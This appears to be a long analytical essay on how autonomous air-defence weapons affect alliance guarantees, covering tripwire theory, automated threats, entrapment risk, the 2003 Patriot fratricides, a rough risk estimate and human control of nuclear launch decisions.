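Automation does better in the last row, where the machines do more damage and fire more reliably. They might, for instance, stop a whole wave of drones that would have overwhelmed human crews. Automation also does better against small attacks. If the adversary stands to gain only 3 from a drone raid, hesitant crews impose too small a loss to deter it by themselves, but the automatic battery imposes a loss of 3.8, which is enough on its own. So an ally might deter raids with automation and still depend on the guarantor to deter an invasion.

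The model leaves out the risk an adversary faces when it holds back, and including that risk would make automation look slightly worse. An adversary compares attacking with holding back, and holding back is less attractive if the battery might kill a lost pilot. With a one-in-ten chance of such a mistake, at the same cost of 4, the automatic battery in the second row would need a pG of 0.11. Automation would look worse still if the adversary thought a mistaken shot could lead to war.

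The formula also treats the two responses as independent, but guarantors have often put soldiers near a border so that an attack on the ally would make their own response more likely.

### When the first casualties are machines

In 1966 Schelling asked what the 7,000 American troops in West Berlin could do against the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die", he answered, and he said they would die in a way that guaranteed the fighting could not stop there. The troops served as a tripwire because an American president could not ignore their deaths.

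Machines can't make a guarantee credible in the way that American troops stationed on an ally's territory can. If an attacker destroys fifty ground robots in the uncrewed zone that NATO plans along its eastern border, no American soldiers die. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million, but the loss didn't oblige Donald Trump to use force. He approved strikes and then called them off, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The United States reportedly carried out a cyberattack instead.

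But replacing soldiers with machines may weaken a guarantee's credibility less than Schelling's argument implies, because soldiers' deaths seem to do less to commit governments to fight than he thought. Reiter and Poast (2021) point out in *The Truth About Tripwires* that attacks on two American destroyers in October 1941 killed 126 Americans, yet President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. The United States also eventually withdrew from Beirut and Mogadishu after losing troops there in 1983 and 1993. Soviet archives suggest that Stalin and Khrushchev never planned to invade West Berlin, so the garrison there may have had no invasion to deter.

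Their main case is Korea. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, and Stalin declined. By September the North Koreans estimated that between 500 and 2,400 remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, insisting that it be too quick for the Americans "to come to their senses."

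The United States entered the war within days of the June invasion, but deterrence had already failed because Stalin had hoped the North would win before American help could make a difference. Reiter and Poast conclude that a force deters when it can shift the local balance of power, and that a few hundred soldiers who can die but not affect the fighting add little. They accept that Stalin had other motives, such as keeping control of the communist world, and that the American withdrawal alone does not explain the invasion.

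This counts against autonomous weapons as a tripwire but is fairly encouraging for their use as a defence. An attacker who hopes to complete a conquest before the guarantor can respond needs speed. Machines that slow the advance in the first hours weaken that hope, whether or not anyone dies operating them. In the model, they work by raising CL.

Surveys of Americans also suggest that tripwires are weak. *The tripwire effect* (Musgrave and Ward, 2023) used a vignette experiment, in which people read versions of a story that differ in one or a few details, and a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a hypothetical crisis at random to estimate how much each one changes people's answers. It found that the tripwire effect was at best far weaker than analysts and policymakers commonly assume. Their earlier working paper, *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), found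 that attacks on troops abroad raised support for escalation only modestly, and that the pattern fitted a desire for revenge better than concern for reputation.

HotAir (2018), an American political blog, quotes figures from a survey that was probably part of the same research. Support for intervening was about 3 percentage points higher when people read that tens of thousands of American troops were in the victim country than when they read of none. A few thousand troops made the same difference, and an alliance treaty raised support by about 5 points. Telling people that the intervention would probably fail, rather than almost certainly succeed, lowered support by about 15 points.

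If that last figure is roughly right, autonomous weapons could strengthen the guarantee indirectly. An ally whose weapons hold off an attack makes the war look winnable to the guarantor, and voters appear to care much more about that than about whether American soldiers are already there. But survey respondents judged whole interventions with stated odds of success, and in a real crisis nobody would know the odds.

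Another survey tested the effect of deaths more directly. The research organisation NORC told 2,000 Americans and 700 former policymakers that China had attacked an American aircraft carrier near an ally, according to an essay republished by Vandenbroeck. Half read that 250 sailors had died and half that nobody had. In the first group, 57 percent supported a counterstrike, compared with 51 percent in the second, so the attack itself accounted for most of the support and the deaths added only six points.

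These surveys don't show that Americans would support retaliation for the loss of a robot almost as readily as for the death of a sailor, because none of them covered an attack on autonomous weapons alone. A carrier has thousands of people on board, and everyone who answered the survey could imagine what had nearly happened to the crew. Supporters of a counterstrike also tended to cite America's reputation, which an attack on a carrier threatens far more than the loss of a drone does.

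American presidents have also tried to avoid being bound by their own tripwires. Reiter (2025), in *Tripwire Force Deployments*, argues that Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not intend the small forces they sent to Europe to tie their hands. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, the US government saw that American deaths might drag the country into an unwanted war and took steps to make such deaths less likely. A government that tried to keep its own soldiers' deaths from drawing it into war is unlikely to let software commit it to one, least of all software that an ally controls.

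### What allies find reassuring

The guarantee also has to convince the protected ally, which may judge a deployment differently from the adversary. Brian Blankenship and Erik Lin-Greenberg compared four kinds of military reassurance: tripwires, fighting forces, temporary demonstrations and forces kept offshore. They relied largely on surveys of defence experts in the Baltic states and Central Europe. In *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, a reply to their article, Mastro reports that those experts felt safest with fighting forces, such as a permanent base or a large ground deployment.

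Fighting forces can resist an attack, and they are also evidence that the guarantor means to stay. An autonomous force may be able to resist an attack without providing much of that evidence. Baltic officials could reasonably like a battery that is always on duty and never rotates home, but they could also suspect that the United States had sent machines because it could easily abandon them.

Mastro objects that a deployment acts as a tripwire because the force is at risk, whatever its size. By that standard, twenty American technicians repairing drones within range of Russian artillery might be a tripwire, even though a thousand drones in a field are not. A guarantor could therefore keep some of the tripwire effect with a maintenance crew, if it were willing to leave the crew there in a crisis. Mastro also doubts that findings from Europe hold in Asia, where even a temporary operation can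 put forces at serious risk. That makes those findings a weak guide to what Tokyo or Seoul would want.

### A commitment the adversary can see

An automatic response can deter an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. In a game of chicken, a driver gains nothing by throwing away the steering wheel if the other driver doesn't see it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will automatically destroy the world after a nuclear attack, but doesn't tell anyone in time to deter one.

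The real Soviet Union later built a less extreme version, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once someone had switched the system on, it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. The system may have reassured Soviet leaders that retaliation would follow their deaths, but Moscow kept it secret for years, so it could hardly deter Americans who hadn't heard of it.

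*A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) applies the same problem to a naval blockade. A defender posts autonomous vessels with orders to attack any foreign ship that comes within a set distance, and tells an approaching fleet that it has switched them to automatic. The outcome depends on whether the vessels behave predictably and whether the fleet believes the message.

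| | The fleet believes the message | The fleet doubts the message |
|---|---|---|
| The vessels are predictable | Both sides know where the line is, the most stable case | The fleet may cross a line that is real |
| The vessels are unpredictable | The bluff works until the fleet finds out | Neither side knows what will happen |

Sacks calls the stable case "tripwire deterrence", although his tripwire is a line that sets off weapons and doesn't involve soldiers' lives. To reach that stable case, he recommends testing autonomous weapons openly enough that an adversary can watch them work.

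Open testing makes sense for deterrence, but it also helps an attacker. If a demonstration convinces Russia that a battery fires at drones once they are 5 km inside Latvia, Russia also learns that drones can safely fly 4 km in. The allies could show how reliably the battery hits its targets and keep the exact limit secret, but they would then lose some of the stability that comes from both sides knowing the limit.

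A harder problem is that an operator can reverse automation in seconds, whereas a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in a game of chicken can't get it back. Satellite photographs of a battery don't show which mode it is in. Russian observers might watch a flawless automatic demonstration on Monday and not know whether a nervous minister had the battery switched to manual on Tuesday. They might also have hacked the system, in which case they could know the setting better than the ally's own government does. The presence of soldiers is easier to verify, because a brigade has barracks and vehicles and can't leave overnight unnoticed.

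The allies could make the commitment more believable by removing the off switch, but hardly anyone in NATO would want that. NATO's principle of governability calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate an AI system that behaves in unintended ways. That ability is a large part of what makes an automatic battery acceptable in peacetime, but it also lets an adversary hope that someone will switch the battery off. A weapon that the allies can stop cannot also bind them, and they are right to choose one they can stop in peacetime over inhabited towns.

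Even an adversary that can see the automated systems may not change its plans much. In the crisis games reported in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, knowing how far a rival had adopted AI had no observable effect on players' strategy.

### Cheap threats and automated ones

Amy Zegart, an American political scientist, argued in *Cheap Fights, Credible Threats* (2018) that the low cost of armed drones can make a threat more credible. A state that can fight cheaply can keep fighting for a long time, so a rival has less reason to expect it to give up. Low cost has seemed a weakness so far in this section, because cheap signals prove little and the loss of a cheap machine obliges nobody to respond. Zegart surveyed 259 foreign military officers and found that they gave costly signals less credit than theorists assume, and that drones might convey resolve.

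Her argument is a useful correction to Schelling's. A guarantor can make a threat believable by binding itself to a painful response, but it can also do so by making the response less painful. If the United States could defend Estonia for months with machines and few casualties, an adversary might well raise its estimate of pG. The argument is much weaker for a war that could turn nuclear, because the guarantor's main fear is then for its own cities, and cheap drones don't reduce that fear.

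Critics have long worried that drones would make governments too willing to use force. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* used survey experiments to test how drones affect American opinion. The experiments concerned remotely piloted aircraft, so some of their lessons may not apply to autonomous ones.

The savings in lives and money probably carry over to autonomous drones, and may grow, since one person can supervise many of them. It is more doubtful that their strikes show resolve. A remote pilot's strike tells the adversary that someone decided that day, knowing the circumstances, that the target was worth attacking, while an autonomous drone's strike shows only that someone was willing to switch it on, perhaps weeks earlier. A long campaign of piloted strikes also shows a government repeatedly choosing to continue, whereas an automatic battery could go on firing after its government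 had lost interest in the fight.

Voters who accept a drone strike because a trained officer chose the target might assign blame differently if a machine chose it. If the machine kills the wrong people, their support for the guarantee could fall just when the ally needs it.

Schwartz and Horowitz come closest to testing automated threats directly. After preregistering their hypotheses, they ran experiments on British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and warns NATO countries, including Britain, not to help in certain ways. Respondents were randomly assigned to read an ambiguous threat, an explicit nuclear threat that people would carry out, or an explicit nuclear threat that an automated launch system would carry out.

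Respondents found explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, more credible than ambiguous ones and were more willing to give in to them. Schwartz and Horowitz also expected automated threats to work better than explicit threats carried out by people, because a computer would carry out the threat even though nuclear war would be ruinous. They found some support for this in all three samples but describe the evidence as "somewhat inconsistent". Members of the public thought an automated system was more likely to cause an accidental launch, but the politicians did not.

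Automated threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. Compared with ambiguous threats, they made the public see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for military spending, and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz say their results are no reason for states to build such systems.

The experiments don't show that an automatic gun battery would make a guarantee more credible. They concern nuclear weapons, and conventional threats remain for later work. Respondents also learned about the automated system from the survey, whereas a government would first have to work out whether such a system existed and was switched on.

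Most importantly, the invader made the threat. The British respondents were in the guarantor's position, deciding whether to help Estonia, and the automated threat was meant to keep them out. If such threats work as the experiments suggest, Russia could use automation to weaken the guarantee by making guarantors more afraid to honour it. With the illustrative numbers above, a threat that lowered pG by only three percentage points would cancel everything Estonia had gained by automating its guns.

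## Whether an ally's machine can drag its guarantor into war

A guarantor may worry more about its ally's automated weapons than about the adversary's. The border battery has killed two Russian airmen by mistake. Their deaths could pull the United States into a war, but only if Moscow blamed the whole alliance rather than just the country that owns the guns, Moscow retaliated with force, and the president believed that the United States must either fight or show its other allies that it would abandon them.

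In Global Security Review, Burak Oktenli warns of entrapment at machine speed. He claims only that this can happen, which is fair, but he leaves out the steps between the ally's shot and the guarantor's predicament. Each of those steps offers a chance to stop, and usually a person decides whether to take it.

The last step is the alliance dilemma. Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984, online 2011) describes a government that fears entrapment if it supports an ally and abandonment if it doesn't. The government must also choose whether to be firm or conciliatory towards the opponent, and the two choices interact. If Washington stands by its ally over the dead airmen, it looks firm to Moscow, and other border states may conclude that they can give their own guns loose firing rules. If it keeps its distance, Moscow may calm down, but the ally may decide that it is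 on its own and automate more. A guarantor can sometimes avoid this choice by talking the ally out of firing, but not when the gun fires automatically.

### A Russian jet in 2015

Much of this chain of events has already happened without autonomous weapons. On November 24, 2015, Turkish fighters shot down a Russian bomber that, by Turkey's account, had spent 17 seconds in Turkish airspace. Gunmen in Syria killed the pilot as he parachuted down, and a Russian marine died in the rescue attempt. The North Atlantic Council met the same day, and NATO's Secretary General expressed solidarity with Turkey and called for calm.

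Russia banned Turkish fruit and package holidays and sent better air defence missiles to Syria, but it didn't attack Turkey. Seven months later the Turkish president sent Moscow a letter of regret. The United States never had to choose between fighting and abandoning an ally, because Russia picked a punishment that kept Washington out.

One case is weak evidence, and Russia was busy in Syria at the time. The Turkish shot was also deliberate, and Moscow knew it. Moscow might react more harshly to a killing it couldn't explain, or more mildly if it believed nobody had intended it.

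Turkey's pilots were also acting on Turkish orders, which made it easier to treat the quarrel as Turkey's. Allies could treat a shot from a battery under national command the same way. But since August 2026 NATO has run a Baltic air defence mission under SACEUR, who is an American general. If a gun in that system kills Russians, Russia can blame NATO with some justification, and the United States can hardly claim it was not involved.

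### How often allies have dragged the United States into war

Several political scientists think guarantors worry too much about being drawn into allies' wars. *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (Beckley 2015) examines how far formal commitments to allies drove each American military conflict since 1948. According to a review of the study, *Article Review 52* (Lind 2016), Beckley found some evidence that an alliance had drawn the United States into 18 of 188 militarised disputes between 1948 and 2010, or just under 10 percent. Those 18 belonged to five conflicts: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo.

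Beckley considers even these five doubtful, because the United States had other reasons to get involved or carefully limited its support. He also finds at least four cases in which allies held the United States back from escalating, and seven in which the United States broke a commitment, restrained an ally from attacking, or both. When it did overreach, he mostly blames American leaders for defining the national interest too broadly.

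In *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States* (2011), the political scientist Tongfi Kim defines entrapment more narrowly than most people do. A state is entangled if an alliance draws it into a conflict in any way, but entrapped only if its ally's aggressive behaviour does so. Kim argues that strong states are rarely entrapped because they have the means to prevent it and can refuse to fight if prevention fails.

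A RAND review of the research, *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* (Priebe, Rooney and colleagues, 2021), supports Kim on the narrow point. It reports that scholars have found no war in which the United States fought for an ally emboldened by an American commitment. They do think alliances helped bring the United States into wars in Korea, Vietnam and Libya, though never as the only cause.

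Lind makes the best objection to Beckley's count, which is that he closely examined only the suspicious cases and set aside 170 other disputes. She argues that he missed the Korean War. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, thought that backing away in 1950 would badly damage American prestige, and the National Security Council worried about American alliances in Europe. Lind also adds the Berlin and Cuban missile crises. With these cases included, the exceptions cover the worst American wars of the Cold War and the moments when nuclear war came closest. She also seems right that the Cold War may be a poor guide to the present.

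This research should give an American official only limited comfort about the border battery. The finding that allies seldom provoke wars on purpose is solid, but it concerns governments that knew what they were doing. An ally whose gun kills two airmen by mistake has not behaved aggressively, so the absence of entrapment in Kim's sense is weak evidence about accidents. It is more relevant to an ally that programs its guns loosely because it counts on American protection, since that would be entrapment in Kim's sense.

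In one of Lind's cases, the United States had no defence treaty with South Korea in 1950 but fought partly because its leaders feared what others would think if it didn't. Similar reasoning could influence a president after a clash over Estonia, regardless of who or what fired first.

Onea's *How to entrap your protector* (2024) also challenges the claim that powerful states can keep themselves safe by narrowing their treaties, using the crisis before the Crimean War as an example. No treaty bound Britain and France to fight for the Ottoman Empire in 1853. Russia destroyed an Ottoman squadron at Sinope that November, which outraged the British public. Britain and France had four months to deliberate before they declared war the following March.

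### The brakes that need time

Guarantors may usually avoid being dragged into wars, but it is unclear whether they still can when an autonomous weapon takes only three seconds to fire the first shot. Beckley names four ways they avoid it: loopholes in alliance agreements, refusing costly commitments, having many allies whose demands offset one another, and using explicit commitments to deter adversaries and restrain allies. Some of these were in place years before any crisis, but others depend on officials talking to each other during one.

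| Brake | When it works | With an automatic gun |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the treaty | Written years before | Survives |
| Conditions on weapons and aid | Agreed months before | Survives |
| A call asking the ally not to fire | Minutes to days before the shot | Lost |
| A call asking the ally not to widen the conflict | Hours to days after the shot | Survives if the other side's response is not automatic too |
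| Other allies urging caution | Days after the shot | Survives on the same condition |
| Refusing to fight | Any time before joining in | Survives, but other allies are watching |

Treaty wording is a guarantor's strongest protection against being drawn into a war its ally starts. When the US Senate approved the defence treaty with South Korea in 1954, it added an understanding that the United States had to help only against an external armed attack. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, had been threatening to march north, and the senators didn't want the United States to be obliged to join him. The North Atlantic Treaty leaves each ally to judge what help is necessary.

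But terms written to restrain a reckless ally are poorly suited to a faulty weapon. Later in 1954, Taiwan's government agreed in an exchange of notes that it would use force only by joint agreement with Washington, except in emergency action that was clearly self-defence. The border battery would have fired under that sort of exception. If Russia then bombed the battery, the ally could also describe the bombing as an external armed attack, which would satisfy the Senate's condition.

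South Korea provides the clearest example of a restraining call. On November 23, 2010, North Korea shelled the island of Yeonpyeong, killing two marines and two civilians. South Korean marines fired back within about 15 minutes. Seoul then planned, but never carried out, a larger reprisal with aircraft as well as artillery, which American leaders thought disproportionate. Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, later wrote that he, President Obama and others were on the phone to their South Korean counterparts for days.

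Washington had no say in those first rounds of return fire, and would have had none if an automatic gun had fired them. The American phone calls were able to prevent a wider conflict because North Korea ceased fire and waited. If North Korea's guns had automatically answered each South Korean shell, the Americans would have been making those calls while the two sides were still firing.

Protected allies can also fear that their guarantor will drag them into a war, and their efforts to restrain it are slower still. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) examines how South Korea tried to restrain the United States in three crises over North Korea's nuclear programme. It describes South Korea consulting within the alliance, appealing to other countries, and making offers to North Korea that might bring it back to talks. The crises ran over 1993–94,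 2002–05 and 2017–18, so Seoul had months or years to try these methods.

These methods would not help South Korea if an American automatic battery there shot down a North Korean aircraft. Seoul is also in a worse position than Washington would be in the reverse case. The United States can decline to fight over a gun in Estonia, but South Korea borders North Korea and doesn't have that choice. Peh and colleagues note that a weaker ally usually lacks the means to prevent entrapment or get out of it. For Tokyo and Seoul, the settings on American machines may deserve as much attention as the settings on their own.

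So an automatic gun completely removes one check, the call before the first shot, and leaves the others weaker or unchanged. That is less alarming than Oktenli's phrase suggests, but it still matters because guarantors then have to rely on the gun not firing at the wrong target.

### What the Patriots shot down in 2003

The Patriot is a highly automated air defence system. In two well-documented mistakes during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and, in April, a US Navy F/A-18.

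| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| What the system reported | A missile homing in on the battery's radar | A ballistic missile |
| What was really there | A jet starting its descent to land | A false track, caused by radar interference, and a friendly jet |
| The last human act | The crew chose to fire in self-defence | An officer ordered launchers to "ready" |
| Deaths | Two | One |

The Tornado's crew and the Patriot's crew both followed their procedures. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. The Patriot crew sent the jet an electronic query to check whether it was friendly and got no reply. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had probably lost power, possibly without triggering a cockpit warning. An unencrypted signal might have saved the jet, but the Patriot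 battery had not loaded the codes for it.

The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. Superiors had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Planners had also routed returning aircraft without considering where the Patriots were.

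American and British officials stressed different things. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports US Central Command's findings that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and that the aircraft's failed transponder had led to the misidentification. On the same day Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told parliament that there was no single cause. Even though these were close allies who had shared their evidence openly, they differed in emphasis, and a border state and Russia would be unlikely to agree even that much.

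After a Patriot shot down a Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any Patriot fired. Units kept their systems in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for over 35 years, investigated the accidents for the US Army. When a false missile track appeared, the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but in automatic mode the system fires as soon as a launcher is ready, and the first available launcher fired.

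According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command's investigators concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. The three posts could not correct one another because all three had been misled by the same false picture. An army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he hadn't cancelled the shot after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

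The safeguard contributed to the accident. Commanders had put a person back in control without changing the system's operating mode, and under pressure the officer forgot or never knew what his order would trigger. An alliance that adds a human veto to an automatic gun could make the same mistake, particularly if the veto belongs to an officer from another country who trained on a different system.

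Tests had already shown that the Patriot could misclassify aircraft, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), but the developers didn't fully fix the problem and crew training never included the warnings. If American crews didn't know about the flaws in their own software, American diplomats are unlikely to know about those in Latvia's.

### Why rare errors were 18 percent of the shots

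American Patriot units fired on eleven targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were Iraqi missiles and two were friendly jets, so 18 percent of the engagements were mistakes. The error rate was much lower as a share of all coalition flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, put the number of flights at 41,000, which means Patriots shot down one friendly jet for every 20,500 flights.

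Both figures are right. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very small chance of misjudging each flight produced a couple of errors alongside nine correct shots. The Defense Science Board estimated that the 60 batteries observed friendly aircraft on possibly millions of occasions. It recommended giving operators more control.

In peacetime the imbalance between harmless aircraft and hostile ones is worse. A battery on the Latvian border might track airliners, crop sprayers and helicopters for years and face very few real attacks. Even if its error rate were very low, a large share of its firings could be mistakes.

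People also misidentify aircraft without much help from software. On the morning of March 2, 2026, local time, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six airmen survived. Accounts differ on whether a machine was at fault. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) says that most observers suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot, while anonymous sources in The Wall Street Journal blamed a piloted Kuwaiti fighter. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that an American F-16 went down near the strait on December 4 after another American aircraft targeted it by mistake.

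Automation might even have saved the Tornado. The Patriot crew believed that a missile was about to kill them. Engineers could program an uncrewed battery to wait longer and risk being hit, and waiting would probably have spared the jet. Waiting is harder to justify when the battery protects a town as well as itself, and a government might not want to risk losing an expensive battery when a track is doubtful. But where the main danger is that a frightened crew will fire by mistake, removing the crew makes a mistaken shot, and therefore entrapment, less likely.

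### A rough estimate of the risk

Suppose an ally's automatic batteries assess 10,000 aircraft tracks a year and wrongly engage one in every 5,000. That makes two wrong engagements a year. Suppose also that each has a 2 percent chance of becoming a crisis in which the guarantor must decide whether to fight. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such crisis is

1 − 0.98² ≈ 4 percent in a year

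1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 percent in ten years

The inputs are invented, but one can be compared with experience. An error rate of one in 5,000 is about four times the rate in Iraq, which was one in 20,500 flights. The Iraq figure is uncertain because it rests on only two errors, which are consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly one in 6,000 to one in 170,000. It also comes from a war, with crowded skies and crews expecting attack.

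Halving any one of the three assumptions lowers the ten-year risk from 33 to 18 percent, so they affect the estimate equally. All three are poorly understood, some more so than others.

| Assumption | Favourable value | Ten-year risk | Unfavourable value | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks a year | 5,000 | 18% | 20,000 | 55% |
| Tracks per wrong engagement | 20,500 | 9% | 1,000 | 87% |
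| Chance that an error becomes a crisis | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 88% |

The assumption about how Moscow will react to a dead crew matters most, because reasonable estimates of the chance of a crisis could differ by a factor of a hundred. An air force can't test that reaction, though it can count its tracks and test its software against recorded ones.

The 2 percent figure would result if one wrong shot in ten killed Russians and Russia answered one in five of those with force. Both fractions could easily be lower. The two Patriot errors hit friendly aircraft, and far more allied and civilian aircraft than crewed Russian ones would fly near a border battery. Russia didn't use force against Turkey after the Turkish shootdown.

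A crisis also may not lead to war. If one in ten did, the ten-year risk of war would be about 4 percent, which is very high for a war between nuclear powers started by a software error.

The average does not show when errors are most dangerous, which planners would want to know. Suppose that 18 of the 20 errors over the decade happen in quiet times, when each has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a crisis, and two happen in tense weeks, when the chance is 15 percent. The total risk hardly changes, at 34 percent, but those two errors account for about three-quarters of the expected crises. If the ally avoided both by keeping its guns on manual in tense weeks, the risk would fall to 9 percent, but those are also the weeks when it would most want them on automatic.

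### Blaming the machine

A government that has killed two airmen by accident needs to convince the Russians that it didn't mean to. This may be easier if a machine fired, because the government can promise to correct the software and even show them the machine's log.

The closest real case is the unarmed Indian cruise missile that landed more than 100 km inside Pakistan on March 9, 2022, damaging property but killing nobody. Two days later India blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance and said it deeply regretted the accident. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation, which it didn't get, but it didn't retaliate. Blaming the equipment probably helped the two nuclear-armed rivals let the matter drop, though it helped much more that nobody had died.

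India soon shifted the blame from the machine to people, dismissing three air force officers that August for departing from procedure. Governments can disown people as well as machines. After the failed coup of July 2016, Turkey detained two pilots involved in shooting down the Russian bomber, and the mayor of Ankara claimed they had belonged to the plotters' network. At the time of the shootdown, Turkey's prime minister had said he gave the order himself.

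Adversaries also have good reason to distrust a technical excuse, since a government that had fired on purpose would offer the same one. Dismissing an officer makes a government's regret more believable because the government gives something up, but it can't punish a classifier. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* raised the related problem that leaders may lack confidence in systems whose workings nobody can explain. An ally that can't tell Washington why its gun fired will struggle to persuade Moscow that the firing was an accident. The weapon's log might help, but sharing it could reveal the firing limit that the ally wants to keep secret.

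Disowning the shot can calm a crisis, but it also weakens deterrence by undoing part of the commitment that automation was supposed to provide. A government that says its battery malfunctioned is telling Russia that the battery is unreliable, and neighbours with the same software will have to switch theirs off or explain why they haven't.

Blaming the machine is a weak legal defence for a state. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and when a gun that the army switched on fires, that counts as the army's conduct. Lawyers disagree about how far an honest mistake excuses the shot. Individuals are less exposed than the state, because criminal liability for a war crime normally requires intent or knowledge. The guarantor doesn't become responsible merely because it has promised to defend the ally, though it might if it controlled the gun or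 knowingly helped with an unlawful attack.

Russia would have no clear right to retaliate either, because most lawyers consider armed reprisals unlawful once an attack is over. If it retaliated anyway, the ally could claim self-defence and ask the United States to join in. The United States could lawfully help, and the treaty would let it decide how.

The United States could also disown an ally's mistaken shot. It did not do so in March 2026, when Kuwait mistakenly shot down three American fighters and Central Command said it was "grateful for the efforts of the Kuwaiti defense forces". It had good reason to be forgiving, since the crews were alive and it needed Kuwait's bases in the middle of a war. If an ally fired on Russians by mistake, an American president would be tempted to say that the gun, the software and the decision to switch it on were all the ally's. That would be an effective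 way to escape entrapment, but to an ally with Russian troops across the border it would sound a lot like abandonment.

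## How a fast conventional clash bears on the nuclear guarantee

A president who disowned an ally's mistaken shot would be trying to keep a small clash from spreading. If it spread anyway, the president might have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons on the ally's behalf. All five recognised nuclear powers say that people will keep control of such decisions, but automated conventional fighting could still affect how soon the president has to decide and what remains of the ally's defences by then.

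### The promise to keep people in charge

An American nuclear strike requires a president to hear the options, choose one and prove his or her identity with a code. Officers then check the order, and at least two people must act together to launch a missile. If missiles were already flying towards the United States, all this could take only minutes, which is still slow compared with a gun that fires within three seconds. After an attack on an ally, the president would probably take much longer, because using nuclear weapons would widen a war that had not yet reached American cities.

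Governments have set out the human role in nuclear weapons use in several texts, most of which appear in the Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

| Text | What people must control |
|---|---|
| Joint paper by the United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
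| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| US defence act for fiscal year 2025 | Carrying out the president's decisions, through "positive human actions" |
| US report to a treaty conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions, "in all cases" |
| Senate committee's draft defence bill, June 2026 | Any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon |

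The word "informing" in the 2022 paper matters most for a fast war. Software that identifies a radar track as a nuclear missile for a warning officer helps to inform the president's decision, so the paper requires a person to be involved at that stage too. The understanding between Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself. According to the text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, an American research project, the American act also states that AI should not compromise "the validation of communications from command authorities", which would cover a faked launch order.

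The Senate draft would flatly prohibit leaving the nuclear launch decision to machines. Senator Elissa Slotkin had proposed such a ban in March, to keep the decision "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines" (Office of Senator Slotkin, *AI GUARDRAILS ACT 1 PAGER*, 2026). But the committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, as the Arms Control Association notes. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's had only got through committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

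There is no agreed definition of what a human in the loop has to do in nuclear operations. The texts that call for one set no minimum time for the decision, so a president with four minutes to decide, one recommendation and a half-destroyed radar network would satisfy all of them.

American policy also allows for a nuclear response to some conventional attacks. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March 2026 that he planned no new formal review of nuclear posture and was content with the declared policy of 2018. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* points out that the 2018 policy allows for nuclear use after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The policy's examples include attacks on American or allied nuclear forces and on the systems that warn of a nuclear attack. A conventional drone could destroy such a warning system.

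### How conventional fighting uses up the time

Many radars and launchers serve both conventional and nuclear forces. A commander who destroys a radar to clear a path for aircraft may also take away the enemy's warning of a nuclear strike, and the enemy can't be sure which the commander intended.

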